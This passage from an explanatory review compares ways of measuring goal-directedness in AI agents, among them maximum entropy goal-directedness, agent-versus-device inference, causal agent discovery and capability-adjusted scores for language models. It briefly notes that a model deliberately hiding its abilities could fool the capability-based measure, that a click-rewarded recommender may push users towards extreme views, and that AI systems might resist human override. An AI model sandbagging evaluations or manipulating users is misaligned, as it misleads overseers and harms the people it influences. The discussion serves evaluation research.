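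The known-utility score is surprisingly low. An optimal policy scores 37.8 for the same reward, so making 10% of moves at random removes over nine tenths of the score. Yet the behaviour is still quite predictable. An agent that chooses between four moves and randomises one time in ten makes its best move 92.5% of the time, and an observer who knew its habits would gain 1.04 of a possible 1.39 nats per move. The known-utility score depends only on expected utility, however, so the random moves must lose the agent a lot of reward, probably because of the cliff. A soft-optimal forecast makes few mistakes where they would lose a lot of reward, whereas this agent makes them as often beside the cliff as anywhere else. The forecast therefore has to be very random overall to match the agent's low expected utility. When the goal is unknown, the network can find a different utility function, under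 which the same mistakes lose less utility.

The known-utility score also rises slightly at the end, from 0.001 to 0.008. The random starting parameters can't be the cause, because the known-utility calculation doesn't use the network. The agent at ε = 0.9 may do slightly worse than one moving entirely at random, because it still tends to move towards a goal beside a cliff. Unsigned MEG counts doing worse than random as goal-directed too. Imperfect convergence of the algorithm could also produce a difference this small.

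In the other experiment, MacDermott and colleagues made the task easier by extending the goal region to k squares along the top row and the back column, and scored an optimal policy for each version.

| Goal squares (k) | Known utility (nats) | Unknown utility (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

A wider goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence of goal-directedness. The unknown-utility score stays high, however, because the optimal policy keeps heading for the nearest goal squares. That policy therefore also does well on a narrower utility function that rewards only those squares, and fewer policies do well on that function.

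MacDermott and colleagues describe the known-utility score as decreasing when the task gets easier, but it rises from 16.8 to 18.9 between k = 3 and k = 4. The definition allows this. For an optimal policy, the score is higher when the agent has fewer equally good moves to choose from along its route. An extra goal square can add good moves, but it can also change the best route. At k = 1 the unknown-utility score is below the known one, which would be impossible if the search were perfect and the network could represent the true reward. The most likely explanation is that the search stopped at a local maximum.

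### The choice of variables

The observer in CliffWorld considered only utility functions of the agent's position. With a freer choice of variables, MEG can give almost any answer.

MacDermott and colleagues point out that if the class of utility functions is rich enough, every deterministic policy has the maximum score with respect to its own actions. To show this, the utility function can depend on what the agent observes and does, with the utility of each action set to the log of the probability that the agent's own policy gives it. With β = 1, exp(Q) at the last decision is then exactly the agent's probability for each action. These probabilities add up to 1, so the soft value passed back to the previous decision is ln 1 = 0, and the same reasoning applies there. The forecast is therefore the agent's own policy, and the score is the entropy of uniform guessing minus the entropy of that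 policy. For a deterministic policy, some of these logs are minus infinity, but replacing them with increasingly large negative numbers gives the same result in the limit.

When the target is the agent's own behaviour, MEG measures only how predictable that behaviour is. The mouse that always goes left scores 0 for cheese and 0.69 for its own moves. Dennett's lectern raised the same problem. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* describes a version from the AI researcher Rohin Shah, in which even a creature that just twitches is maximising some utility function, such as one that rewards twitching in exactly that way. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it writes would tell us little.

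Their remedy is to leave the agent's actions out of the target, though an observer could also penalise complicated utility functions. Leaving out the actions isn't always enough, because other variables can reveal them. For example, if the target consists of where the cheese was and whether the mouse got it, the two together show which way the mouse went. The always-left mouse now scores 0.69, because its behaviour fits a goal of getting cheese on the left and avoiding cheese on the right. The score of the mouse that always succeeds on the left but only 60% of the time on the right rises from 0.19 to 0.36, because the observer can now suppose that it cares more about cheese on the left.

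Adding variables can never lower the score, since every utility function of the old variables is still available. Omitting variables can hide a goal completely. If a mouse always heads for the warmer side of the grid and the observer records only cheese, the mouse scores 0 whenever warmth and cheese are unrelated. The same can happen when the observer leaves out other agents. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat MEG as the evidence that a set of variables provides about a goal, and warn that the absence of such evidence doesn't show that an agent has no goals.

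### This cheese, any cheese or food

Even with the right variables, it may be unclear how specific a goal is. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, whether it really wants to stave off hunger, whether it would run after a new piece that replaced the old one, and whether legally owning the cheese would satisfy it. More generally, they ask how to distinguish a goal from the same goal with an added condition, such as winning a tennis match from winning it by a certain margin. They doubt we can do this without defining the goals precisely, which they think is impractical outside toy examples.

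In a toy example, at least, MEG does distinguish them. Here are the scores of three mice that face the four doors (two pieces of cheese, some bread, and nothing):

| What the mouse does | Wants the first piece | Wants any cheese | Wants any food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the first piece | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Takes either piece equally often | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Takes each of the three foods equally often | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.29 |

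Each mouse gets its highest score for the goal that matches the range of things it takes. But the mouse that always takes the first piece may want any cheese, and take that piece out of habit or because the first door is nearest. MEG still gives the narrow goal twice the score, just as it favoured a few nearby squares in CliffWorld when the reward covered more squares. To test this, one could take away the first piece and see whether the mouse goes for the other cheese, the bread, or neither.

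*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes an agent, built on the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, that had to reach a goal square in a grid. In one version a locked door blocked the way, and the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs. In this version, 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key, though some would have done so by chance. In grids with two equally short routes, the agent picked up a useless key lying on one of them 67% of the time. The goal "reach the goal square" predicts most of the agent's moves, but "reach the goal square and pick up keys on the way" may predict them better. The runs don't show whether the agent wants keys or expects them to be useful.

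### What behaviour shows about new environments

MEG scores an agent on the situations it encounters, so two almost identical policies can have very different scores, as MacDermott and colleagues warn. In the earlier maze, one way at a fork leads to a junction with cheese and the other to an empty room. Two mice would both turn towards the cheese if they reached the junction, but at the fork one goes to the junction and the other to the empty room. The first scores 1.39. The second scores 0.29, or −0.29 with the sign correction, because it never reaches the junction, where it would have behaved like the first. The researchers suggest that interventions could help separate true goals from spurious ones that happen to fit in one environment, but leave this to future work.

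An observer who can't run the interventions has to predict their results from past behaviour. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove limits on how well this can work, even under assumptions that favour the observer. They assume that the observer knows the agent's utility function, and that the agent always chooses the action with the highest expected utility according to its internal model of the world. They also assume that this model correctly predicts the effects of every action in the environment where the observer has watched the agent. The observer doesn't know the rest of the model.

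Their example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Patients come in five equally common hidden types, which differ in blood pressure and in how they respond:

| Hidden type | Blood pressure | Recovers with treatment 0 | Recovers with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | No | Yes |
| 2 | Low | No | Yes |
| 3 | Low | Yes | No |
| 4 | High | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Low | No | No |

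Treatment 0 works for 40% of patients and treatment 1 for 60%, so the system chooses treatment 1. Suppose doctors want to use the system for patients who take a second drug, which sets their blood pressure to high. Which treatment will it choose?

The data can't settle this, because nobody has seen how types 2, 3 and 5 respond when their blood pressure is high. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that match everything in the table above but make different assumptions about these unobserved cases. In one, treatment 0 would now work for 20% of patients and treatment 1 for 80%. In the other, treatment 0 would work for 80% and treatment 1 for 40%. Systems using these models would have behaved identically so far, but would choose opposite treatments for the new patients.

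Bellot and colleagues also prove exactly when the observer can rule out an action after an intervention that sets a variable to a known value. In this example, the observer can rule out a treatment if another does better even when that other treatment fails for every patient the data don't cover and the doubtful one succeeds for all of them. Patients who already had high blood pressure and recovered with treatment 1 make up 40% of the total, so treatment 1 works for at least 40%. The corresponding figure for treatment 0 is 20%, and the uncovered patients could add another 60%, so treatment 0 works for at most 80%. The difference is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, so the observer can't rule out treatment 0. The opposite comparison gives 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8, so the observer can't rule out treatment 1 either.

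Prediction works better when the intervention changes little. If 90% of patients already had high blood pressure, and treatment 1 worked for 80% of them and treatment 0 for 40%, then after the intervention treatment 1 would work for at least 72% of all patients and treatment 0 for at most 46% (36% + 10%). The observer could then be sure that the system wouldn't choose treatment 0. Watching the system in several environments also tightens the bounds. But if the observer knows that something about blood pressure will change but not how, no amount of past behaviour can rule out any action.

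An observer who is unsure of the goal can predict even less. Suppose the medical system has learned its own idea of health, which agrees with recovery in at least 90% of cases where the patient recovers. The bounds widen from −0.4 to −0.64 and from −0.8 to −0.82. If the system's idea of health might be unrelated to recovery, both bounds are −1, which gives the observer no information.

These are worst-case results because they count every world model that fits the data, however strange. Bellot and colleagues show that knowing the causal structure can narrow the range. Still, the results limit what an observer can conclude from a high MEG score. Even an observer who is certain that the medical system's goal is for patients to recover can't say which treatment it will choose when the blood pressure drug arrives.

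### Can the measurement be objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. If, as Dennett held, we are justified in attributing goals when this helps to predict behaviour, several different attributions can be valid at once, each in its own context. A score then describes how the system relates to the framework the observer used to model it, not an underlying property of the system. Researchers who treat the score as tracking a real goal bring back the assumption that goals exist inside the system, which the intentional stance was supposed to avoid. Rajcic and Søgaard add that anyone who probes for intentional behaviour will find it.

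*Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, reaches a similar view of agency as a whole. It argues that we can decide whether a system is an agent only relative to a reference frame, which consists of four choices by the observer: where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which causal variables to use in judging whether it is the source of its own actions, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. Without a standard for meaningful goals, even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees would count as pursuing one. The argument is philosophical, and the paper leaves a formal definition of reference frames and a proof to future work.

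An agent's MEG score can depend a lot on where we draw the boundary between the agent and its environment. Suppose the 80% mouse uses a random process in its brain to decide when to go the wrong way. If we count this process as part of the mouse, its behaviour is partly random, and it scores 0.19 with respect to its own observations and moves. If we count the process as part of the environment and let the mouse observe it, the mouse's policy is deterministic and it scores 0.69. But for the goal of getting cheese, the mouse scores 0.19 either way, because it gets the cheese just as often.

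*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that frame-dependence would make agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. It proposes looking for agency in how a system processes information instead. The objection confuses being independent of any frame with being objective once a frame is chosen. A car's speed depends on a frame of reference, but anyone can check its speed relative to the road. Similarly, observers who agree on the decisions, the targets and the class of utility functions can get different MEG results only by making a mistake or searching badly. The comparison is limited because physics has exact rules for converting speeds between frames, while MEG has only partial ones, such as the theorem about intermediate variables and the fact that adding targets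 never lowers the score.

An observer who looks for goal-directedness will not always find it. A mouse that flips a fair coin scores 0 for every utility function, and in CliffWorld a flexible network detected almost no goal-directedness in an agent that moved mostly at random. Rajcic and Søgaard are right, though, that an observer can always find it in a deterministic agent if the observer may choose the variables freely.

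In *The Veto Variable*, a paper on why AI systems might resist human override, Clark (2026) replies to the worry that goals are only interpretations. MEG makes the interpretation explicit, since the score is relative to stated candidate goals. Clark accepts that the score shows only that some utility function fits the behaviour well, not that this function is the agent's own. That is less than many people want from a test for goals, but it is enough to compare two agents in the same environment with the same candidate goals, or one agent before and after further training. Rajcic and Søgaard come close to accepting this. They don't consider the measures fundamentally misguided and are open to treating them as practical tools, provided researchers state their assumptions prominently and use the measures only in suitable settings.

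Choosing the frame is harder. Following Dennett, *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* suggests that an observer might choose the frame that predicts best. Predictive power isn't enough with MEG, because the agent's own observations and actions always give the highest score, and the best hypothesis would then be that the agent wants to do whatever it does. An observer could penalise complicated utility functions, but must then decide how heavily. Alternatively, the observer can choose the variables before looking at the behaviour and test the resulting goal in an environment the agent hasn't met, where a goal that only restates past behaviour can't predict what the agent will do.

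## Other ways to measure goal-directedness

A stone that never moves can get a positive MEG score, because a goal only has to predict its behaviour better than random guessing. Dennett's test is harder because it requires the goal to improve on what we already knew. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) comes closer to his test by comparing the goal with a mechanical explanation of the same behaviour.

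### Agent or device

Their observer records what a system perceives and does at each step, then considers two kinds of explanation. A device is a rule that maps inputs straight to outputs, such as "if there is a wall in front, turn right". An agent has a utility function and usually takes the best action for it. There are many possible devices and many possible agents, so the observer averages the probability that each kind gives to the recorded actions, with more weight on hypotheses that seemed more plausible beforehand. If the system was equally likely to be a device or an agent at the outset, Bayes' rule gives

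P(agent | record) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device),

where M_agent and M_device are the two averages.

For example, suppose we watch the mouse for 20 days, with the cheese on the left on ten of them and on the right on the other ten. The possible devices go left with one fixed probability when the cheese is on the left and another when it is on the right. The possible agents want cheese and go the right way with some fixed probability. If every value of these probabilities is equally likely beforehand, as Orseau and colleagues assume, we get:

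| What the mouse does | M_device | M_agent | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 1/121 | 1/21 | 0.85 |
| Always goes left | 1/121 | about 1 in 3.9 million | 0.00003 |

The devices have two unknown probabilities and the agents have only one, so the agents explain the cheese-seeking mouse more simply. For the always-left mouse, the odds favor a device by about 32,000 to 1. MEG also gives this mouse a score of 0 for cheese, but it doesn't test whether a habit explains the mouse's behavior better.

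The evidence that the cheese-seeking mouse is an agent grows slowly. After 200 days the odds are only about 51 to 1, because a device needs just two entries to describe everything the mouse does. Under MEG, whose baseline is random guessing, the odds double every day.

Describing a system by its goal helps more when its behaviour is complicated. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the neural network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

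In the experiments, a triangle moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices reacted to the triangle's last move and to what was in front of it, and each agent's goal was to reach one of the balloons. The table gives the negative log probability of each path in nats, so lower numbers mean better predictions.

| What the triangle did | Devices | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
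| Followed the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps (the shortest route takes 36) | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The direct route to the magenta balloon favours an agent by about 940 to 1, and the clumsy route to the blue balloon favours one by almost 100,000 to 1. A long route with many mistakes can still be strong evidence of a goal if the balloon is hard to reach just by reacting to walls.

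A weakness of the method is that it assumes one of the two explanations must be right. For the random path, it gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device, even though guessing uniformly among four moves would score 138.6, better than either explanation.

The result also depends on which agents the observer considers. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. Devices scored 64.5 and agents with a single fixed goal scored 92.1 (lower is better), so the triangle looked like a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the agents' score fell to 30.3, so the triangle looked like an agent.

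One could try to avoid such choices by considering every possible program and giving shorter ones more weight. But a short program can contain a general planning method, so any agent can also be described as a device using a program that is only slightly longer. Penalising slow programs fixes this, but if the penalty applies to planning by devices and not by agents, everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating with a heavier penalty on complicated utility functions, and accept that the resulting probability is subjective.

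The method assesses one system at a time. Another agent can appear only as part of the environment, in the fixed rule that determines what the system observes next.

### Agents that would adapt

A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the water. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Discovering Agents* that a method like that of Orseau and colleagues could mistake the rock for an agent, because it uses only what a system actually does. They also object that very simple behaviour leaves nothing to compress, which is why the evidence about the mouse grew so slowly. They propose instead that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The rock is not an agent by this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

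Their example is a mouse on ice, with one square to its left and one to its right. With probability p = 0.75 it ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and going left 30% of the time. If the ice changes so that p = 0.25, the figures swap and the mouse should go left. The same happens if p stays at 0.75 and q falls to 0.1.

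To represent such changes, Kenton and colleagues add a mechanism variable for each ordinary variable in the causal graph, which determines how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mechanism variable for the mouse's position is p, the one for getting the cheese is q, and the one for the mouse's move is its policy. An arrow from p to the policy means that the mouse changes its policy when the ice changes.

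The mouse can adapt only if it knows about the change, so Kenton and colleagues imagine putting the mouse on the ice many times. A change to a mechanism applies in every trial, so that the mouse can learn about it. A change to an ordinary variable applies in a single trial after the mouse has finished learning, for example one push to the left.

Their procedure takes the results of such experiments as input. For every ordered pair of variables, the experimenter holds all the others fixed, changes the first of the pair and checks whether the second responds. The ice example has six variables and so 30 ordered pairs, and the experimenter has to test each pair at many settings of the other four variables.

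Further experiments identify what the mouse wants for its own sake. If its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops responding to how slippery the ice is, so position mattered only as a means. It still responds to changes in where the cheese is likely to be, provided its moves can affect whether it gets the cheese. The procedure then labels the move as a decision and the cheese as its utility. It outputs a diagram of the decisions and utilities, grouped by agent, but doesn't score how goal-directed each agent is.

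Kenton and colleagues prove that this diagram is correct under five assumptions. The most demanding is that every agent chooses optimally in every situation, after every intervention, given what the other agents do. A mouse that goes the right way 80% of the time violates this assumption. The procedure can still find the mouse's decision if the mouse's policy responds to the interventions, but it may also mislabel other variables as decisions.

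By this definition, whether a thermostat is an agent depends on what we count as part of it. Levine's thermostat keeps sending the same signals when it is wired to a cooler, so it isn't an agent on its own. But its designers would have built it differently for a cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy from rewards. The training process adapts to a changed environment, but the finished policy generally doesn't. AI systems that keep learning from recent experience while in use would count as agents.

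Other agents appear explicitly in these diagrams, and leaving one out can give the wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues describe a common design for reinforcement learning in which a "critic" estimates the reward of each action and an "actor" picks an action using those estimates. The critic's utility is the accuracy of its estimates, and the actor's is the estimate for the action it picks. Together the two are trying to influence the world, because the actor follows estimates that the critic fits to real rewards. A diagram that treats only the critic as an agent wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to do so.

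People can be left out in a similar way. A content recommender rewarded for clicks may push its users towards extreme views, which make their clicks easier to predict. *Agent Incentives* proposed rewarding the recommender for clicks predicted by a model of each user's original opinions, so that it would gain nothing by changing those opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that this depends on where the model comes from. If engineers fit it to past clicks, then any change in how people react to recommendations changes the fitted model, and with it the recommender's policy. The recommender therefore adapts to how it influences people, although the ordinary influence diagram doesn't show this connection.

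MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote *Discovering Agents*, say that paper inspired their own but raise several objections to it. The main one is that nothing defines which variables are mechanisms. In their example, a mouse sees the cheese and moves towards it. We could treat the position of the cheese as an ordinary variable or as a mechanism that determines which move succeeds. The causal relationships are essentially the same either way, but the procedure in *Discovering Agents* finds an agent only if we call the position a mechanism.

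Imagining repeated trials partly answers this objection, because a mechanism is then whatever stays fixed from one trial to the next. But someone still has to decide what counts as a trial. If each day is a trial, a mouse that runs to wherever it sees the cheese follows one fixed policy all year. If each trial is a month in which the cheese stays put, the same mouse changes its policy from "go left" to "go right" when the cheese moves.

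MacDermott and colleagues also object to the procedure's yes-or-no answer, since Dennett's view allows for degrees of agency. The procedure assumes that the agent's utility is already a variable in the model, whereas MEG adds it as a hypothesis. They regard the procedure as theoretical, while MEG is straightforward to compute in small environments. They suggest also computing MEG after interventions, which would combine a graded score with the test that the rock fails.

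### Performance compared with ability

A mouse may miss the cheese because it doesn't care or because it has a bad nose. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, argue that earlier measures, including MEG, fail to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

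GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_able − R_random).

R_actual is the agent's average reward, R_random is the reward for acting at random, and R_able is the most that an agent with the same abilities could get. A score of 1 means the agent makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance. A score above 1 means the researchers have underestimated its abilities.

Suppose one mouse always follows its nose, which is right 80% of the time. Its expected utility is 0.6, the best it can do with that nose, so it scores 1. Another mouse has a perfect nose but goes the right way only 80% of the time. Its expected utility is also 0.6, but it could have achieved an expected utility of 1, so it scores 0.6. MEG gives both mice 0.19 if the observer's diagram assumes that they know where the cheese is.

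Rajcic and Søgaard think this approach could in theory handle their examples of the cheese-craving stone and the black hole. As written, though, the formula is undefined for both. Neither the stone nor the mouse can do better than acting at random, so the numerator and denominator are both zero.

Estimating R_able is the hard part. Everitt and colleagues estimate it by splitting a task into parts and testing a language model on each part separately. In the simplest task, the model is given three, four or five blocks and has to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, and the model can measure any of them as often as it likes. Each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, which is 0.8 cm for an 8 cm block. Averaging 16 measurements would reduce this to 0.2 cm.

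In a separate test, the model only has to estimate the height of one block. The researchers record its errors, add errors of this size to the true heights in 10,000 simulated tasks, and pick the two blocks that then seem tallest. The average height of the resulting towers is R_able. Suppose the blocks are 6, 7 and 9 cm tall, so a random pair makes a tower of 14.7 cm on average. If the simulated towers average 15.9 cm and the model's real ones 15.5 cm, they beat the random average by 1.2 cm and 0.8 cm. The model's score is 0.8 / 1.2, or about 0.7.

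In another task, the model gets the heights of the blocks and has to divide them into two towers as close in height as possible. In a harder version, the model also has to build the towers, while one action in five goes wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes appear. The last task combines all of this with measuring the blocks.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025: OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo; Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku; and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but they appeared to fall slightly short on the tasks that required measuring.

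Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only a step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but continued without taking them. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers somewhat, but they remained well below what it was capable of.

The scores differ from ordinary performance. No model built the two equal towers perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high on that task because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o followed a building plan almost perfectly when tested on that alone, but did no better than the others on the full task, so they scored lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model as well as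 the task.

AI companies have since released several generations of more capable models, so we can infer little about current agents from these scores. Everitt and colleagues also left out the reasoning models of the time, which kept making up the environment's replies instead of waiting for them.

A low score may mean that a model is pursuing a goal other than the assigned one. Everitt and colleagues point out that they measure only the goal in the prompt, and that developers may have trained the models to give short answers, which conflicts with measuring a block 16 times.

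Their method also assumes that a model tries harder on the small tests than on the full task. If a model holds back equally on both, R_able falls along with R_actual and the model can still score close to 1. A model that deliberately hides its abilities could therefore look fully goal-directed.

The block tasks have no other agents. In a game against an opponent, R_able would depend on the opponent's policy as well as the model's abilities.

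### Reading an agent's beliefs

An agent can also fail because it is wrong about where things are, like the mouse that looks for cheese that isn't there. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes an attempt to recover an agent's beliefs from inside GPT-OSS-20B, the agent that sometimes fetched a useless key.

The researchers first compared the agent's moves with the best possible ones in grids of different sizes. With no walls, all of its moves were optimal, but in dense mazes only 67% were. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This suggests that the agent was responding to the structure of the task rather than the details of a particular layout.

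They then trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict what was in each square of the grid from the model's internal activations. A probe with a hidden layer was right about 70 to 76% of the time, while a linear probe was right only 39% of the time on grids where the other reached 76%. The resulting maps were blurry, but on average they placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, even in a 15 by 15 grid. Walls were harder to recover.

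The researchers used these maps to check whether a bad move made sense given what the agent seemed to believe. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. The figure ranged from 88% in grids with few walls to 37% in dense mazes.

Chance could account for part of this. In an open grid, two of the four moves usually lead towards any given square, so a wrong map will often make a wrong move look right by chance. In mazes, where usually only one move is right, the decoded maps explained far fewer mistakes. The decoded maps also predicted the agent's moves slightly worse overall than the real grid did. The match improved when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, which they interpret as evidence that the agent plans under uncertainty. But each extra position can only add to the moves that count as optimal,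 so the match was bound to improve.

Other probes predicted the agent's plans. Before the model wrote out its reasoning, a probe predicted its next move correctly 42% of the time. It got the next five moves all right in 7% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing, so the model's activations contain some information about its route before it writes anything. After the reasoning, the probe's accuracy on the next move rose to 66%, while the accuracy of the decoded maps fell from 75% to 60%, so reasoning seems to shift the activations towards the immediate decision.

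A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether the model used this information, the researchers replaced some of its activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's choice of move only when they replaced activations in every layer at once. Replacing them in a single layer, at the text positions where the probes had worked, had no effect. The maps may therefore reflect the model's beliefs without determining its moves.

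The agent is the only thing in these grids that moves or makes decisions. If it had a rival, a map of the squares would not be enough to judge the agent's moves, because the best move could depend on what the agent expected the rival to do.

### Probing for goal-directedness itself

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, use classifiers to detect goal-directedness directly, without first specifying a goal. They consider policies that are optimal, or nearly so, for many different reward functions to be more goal-directed. To measure this, they compare two ways of generating a policy. One is to pick a policy at random. The other is to pick a reward function at random and then find an optimal policy for it. The goal-directedness of a policy is

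G = P(policy | random reward) / P(policy | random policy).

Suppose a mouse at a fork can go to a junction that leads to rooms A and B, or straight to room C. Its policy specifies which way to turn at the fork and at the junction, so there are four policies, each with probability 1/4 if we choose one at random. If we instead choose the rooms' rewards at random, each room is the best one a third of the time. "Go to the junction, then to A" is optimal with probability 1/3, so its G is 4/3. "Go to C, but turn towards A at the junction" is optimal only when C is best and A beats B, which has probability 1/6, so its G is 2/3. Policies that go to the junction get a higher G because the junction leads to more rooms, regardless of what the mouse wants there.

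Calculating these probabilities is impractical in larger environments, so Xu and Rivera generate equal numbers of policies each way and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a probability p that a policy came from a random reward, G is p / (1 − p). A probability of 0.8 gives a G of 4.

They also use sparse reward functions, which are zero or nearly zero almost everywhere. These are simpler to specify, and an agent that pursues one may have to plan many steps ahead. They get a second version of G by comparing policies for sparse and ordinary random rewards.

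In random ten-state environments, the most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state forever, since policies that did were less likely to have come from a reward function. Visiting states with more ways out made a policy more likely to have come from one. The classifiers couldn't reliably separate sparse from dense rewards here. In less structured environments, the optimal policies were spread almost evenly over all possible policies, so they were hard to tell from random ones.

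A test in Taxi, a simple game about picking up and delivering a passenger, was inconclusive. The game's reward is fairly sparse, since most of it comes from a successful delivery, but the classifiers rated policies trained on it as if they had been trained on dense rewards. Xu and Rivera suggest this is because a taxi can deliver its passenger only once, whereas the policies used to train the classifiers could collect the same reward repeatedly.

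Their language model experiment used LLaMA-2-7B, which Meta released in 2023. They trained copies of it further on maths problems, scoring some on every token (a word or part of a word) of the text and others on only one or ten tokens. They then trained a classifier to tell the copies apart by their activations. On copies trained on a different set of maths problems, the classifier correctly ranked one-token training as the sparsest, followed by ten-token training and then training on every token.

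This probably has little to do with goals. If the scored tokens are chosen at random, as the paper's main text describes, the average score is the same as when every token counts. Both kinds of copy are learning to predict the same text, but one gets less feedback per example. (The appendix describes code that scores only the last tokens instead, which would change what the model learns but still wouldn't give it a distant goal to plan for.) The classifier may have detected only how much feedback each copy received.

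Rajcic and Søgaard object more generally to probing for goals. Different systems can pursue the same goal through different internal workings, so a probe that works on one may fail on another. A system may also represent only part of its goal. For example, a mouse could search for cheese while being aware only of looking for something yellow. They also cite a study in which mouse brains tracked progress through a task, and conclude that an animal can reach a goal without representing it.

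To support this objection, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then used linear and non-linear classifiers to predict each network's task from its raw weights, and both kinds did no better than chance. They conclude that the networks don't encode their goals directly, and that most pairs of goals can't be distinguished in this way.

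But if networks trained on the two tasks behave differently, their weights must contain information about the task, because the weights determine everything a network does. In a linear network with several layers, the product of the weight matrices describes the network's behaviour. Many different sets of weights give the same product, so a classifier given only the raw weights can easily miss what those sets have in common. The experiment shows only that these classifiers failed to find the information with at most 1,000 examples.

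The experiment has little bearing on large models for other reasons too. The probes in the GPT-OSS-20B study read the activations of one model while it worked on a task, so they didn't need to work across 1,000 separately trained networks. Xu and Rivera compared copies of the same original model, whose internal workings are likely to be similar. And the small networks only sorted points into two classes, without choosing actions to bring anything about. The result does support a narrower warning, that a probe which works on one model may not work on another trained separately.

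MacDermott and colleagues think that understanding a network's internal workings could eventually reveal which variables it is trying to influence, in a way that generalises to new environments, but for now they consider behavioural methods more practical. They plan to combine the two by computing MEG for utility functions that take a network's hidden states as input. This would test whether the goals that best predict an agent's behaviour concern things the agent represents.

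## Where the independence assumptions enter and what they cost

In the experiments described so far, nothing in the environment had goals of its own. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that researchers can measure goal-directedness only by assuming that other agents' decisions don't affect the agent's utility. They call this the most substantial assumption behind the measures and say that where it is false, the estimate is "bound to fail in predicting future behavior". *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* has since repeated the objection, listing multi-agent settings among the conditions in which behavioural measures falter.

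### Two mice in a grid

The paper's example is the pair of mice introduced earlier, a and b. Both smell the cheese and move at the same moment, but each can also see what the other decides. In the cooperative version, both mice benefit if either finds the cheese, while in the competitive version each wants to get there first.

Rajcic and Søgaard hold that in the cooperative version, agent a's utility doesn't depend on agent b's decision. In the competitive version it does, and what each agent should do depends on what the other will do. Letting b watch a move first doesn't solve the problem. If b sees agent a walking away from the cheese, a may have a bad nose or be bluffing, and b can't tell which without knowing how a makes its decisions. They conclude that modeling mutual influence is computationally intractable, but leaving it out gives wrong answers.

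This argument conflates the two assumptions we distinguished earlier. The main text describes outcome independence, the assumption that b's decisions don't affect a's utility. But a footnote to the "bound to fail" sentence explains the failure differently: a mouse that thinks its actions can't influence b is missing a crucial part of the reasoning. This is an objection to policy independence, the assumption that b's policy stays the same when a's changes.

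### What each assumption removes from the calculation

Suppose both mice smell which side the cheese is on (s) and then move at the same time. MEG's forecasts for a depend on the expected utility of each move a could make:

E[U_a | d_a, s] = Σ π_b(d_b | s) × U_a(s, d_a, d_b).

The sum is over b's possible moves d_b, and π_b is b's policy.

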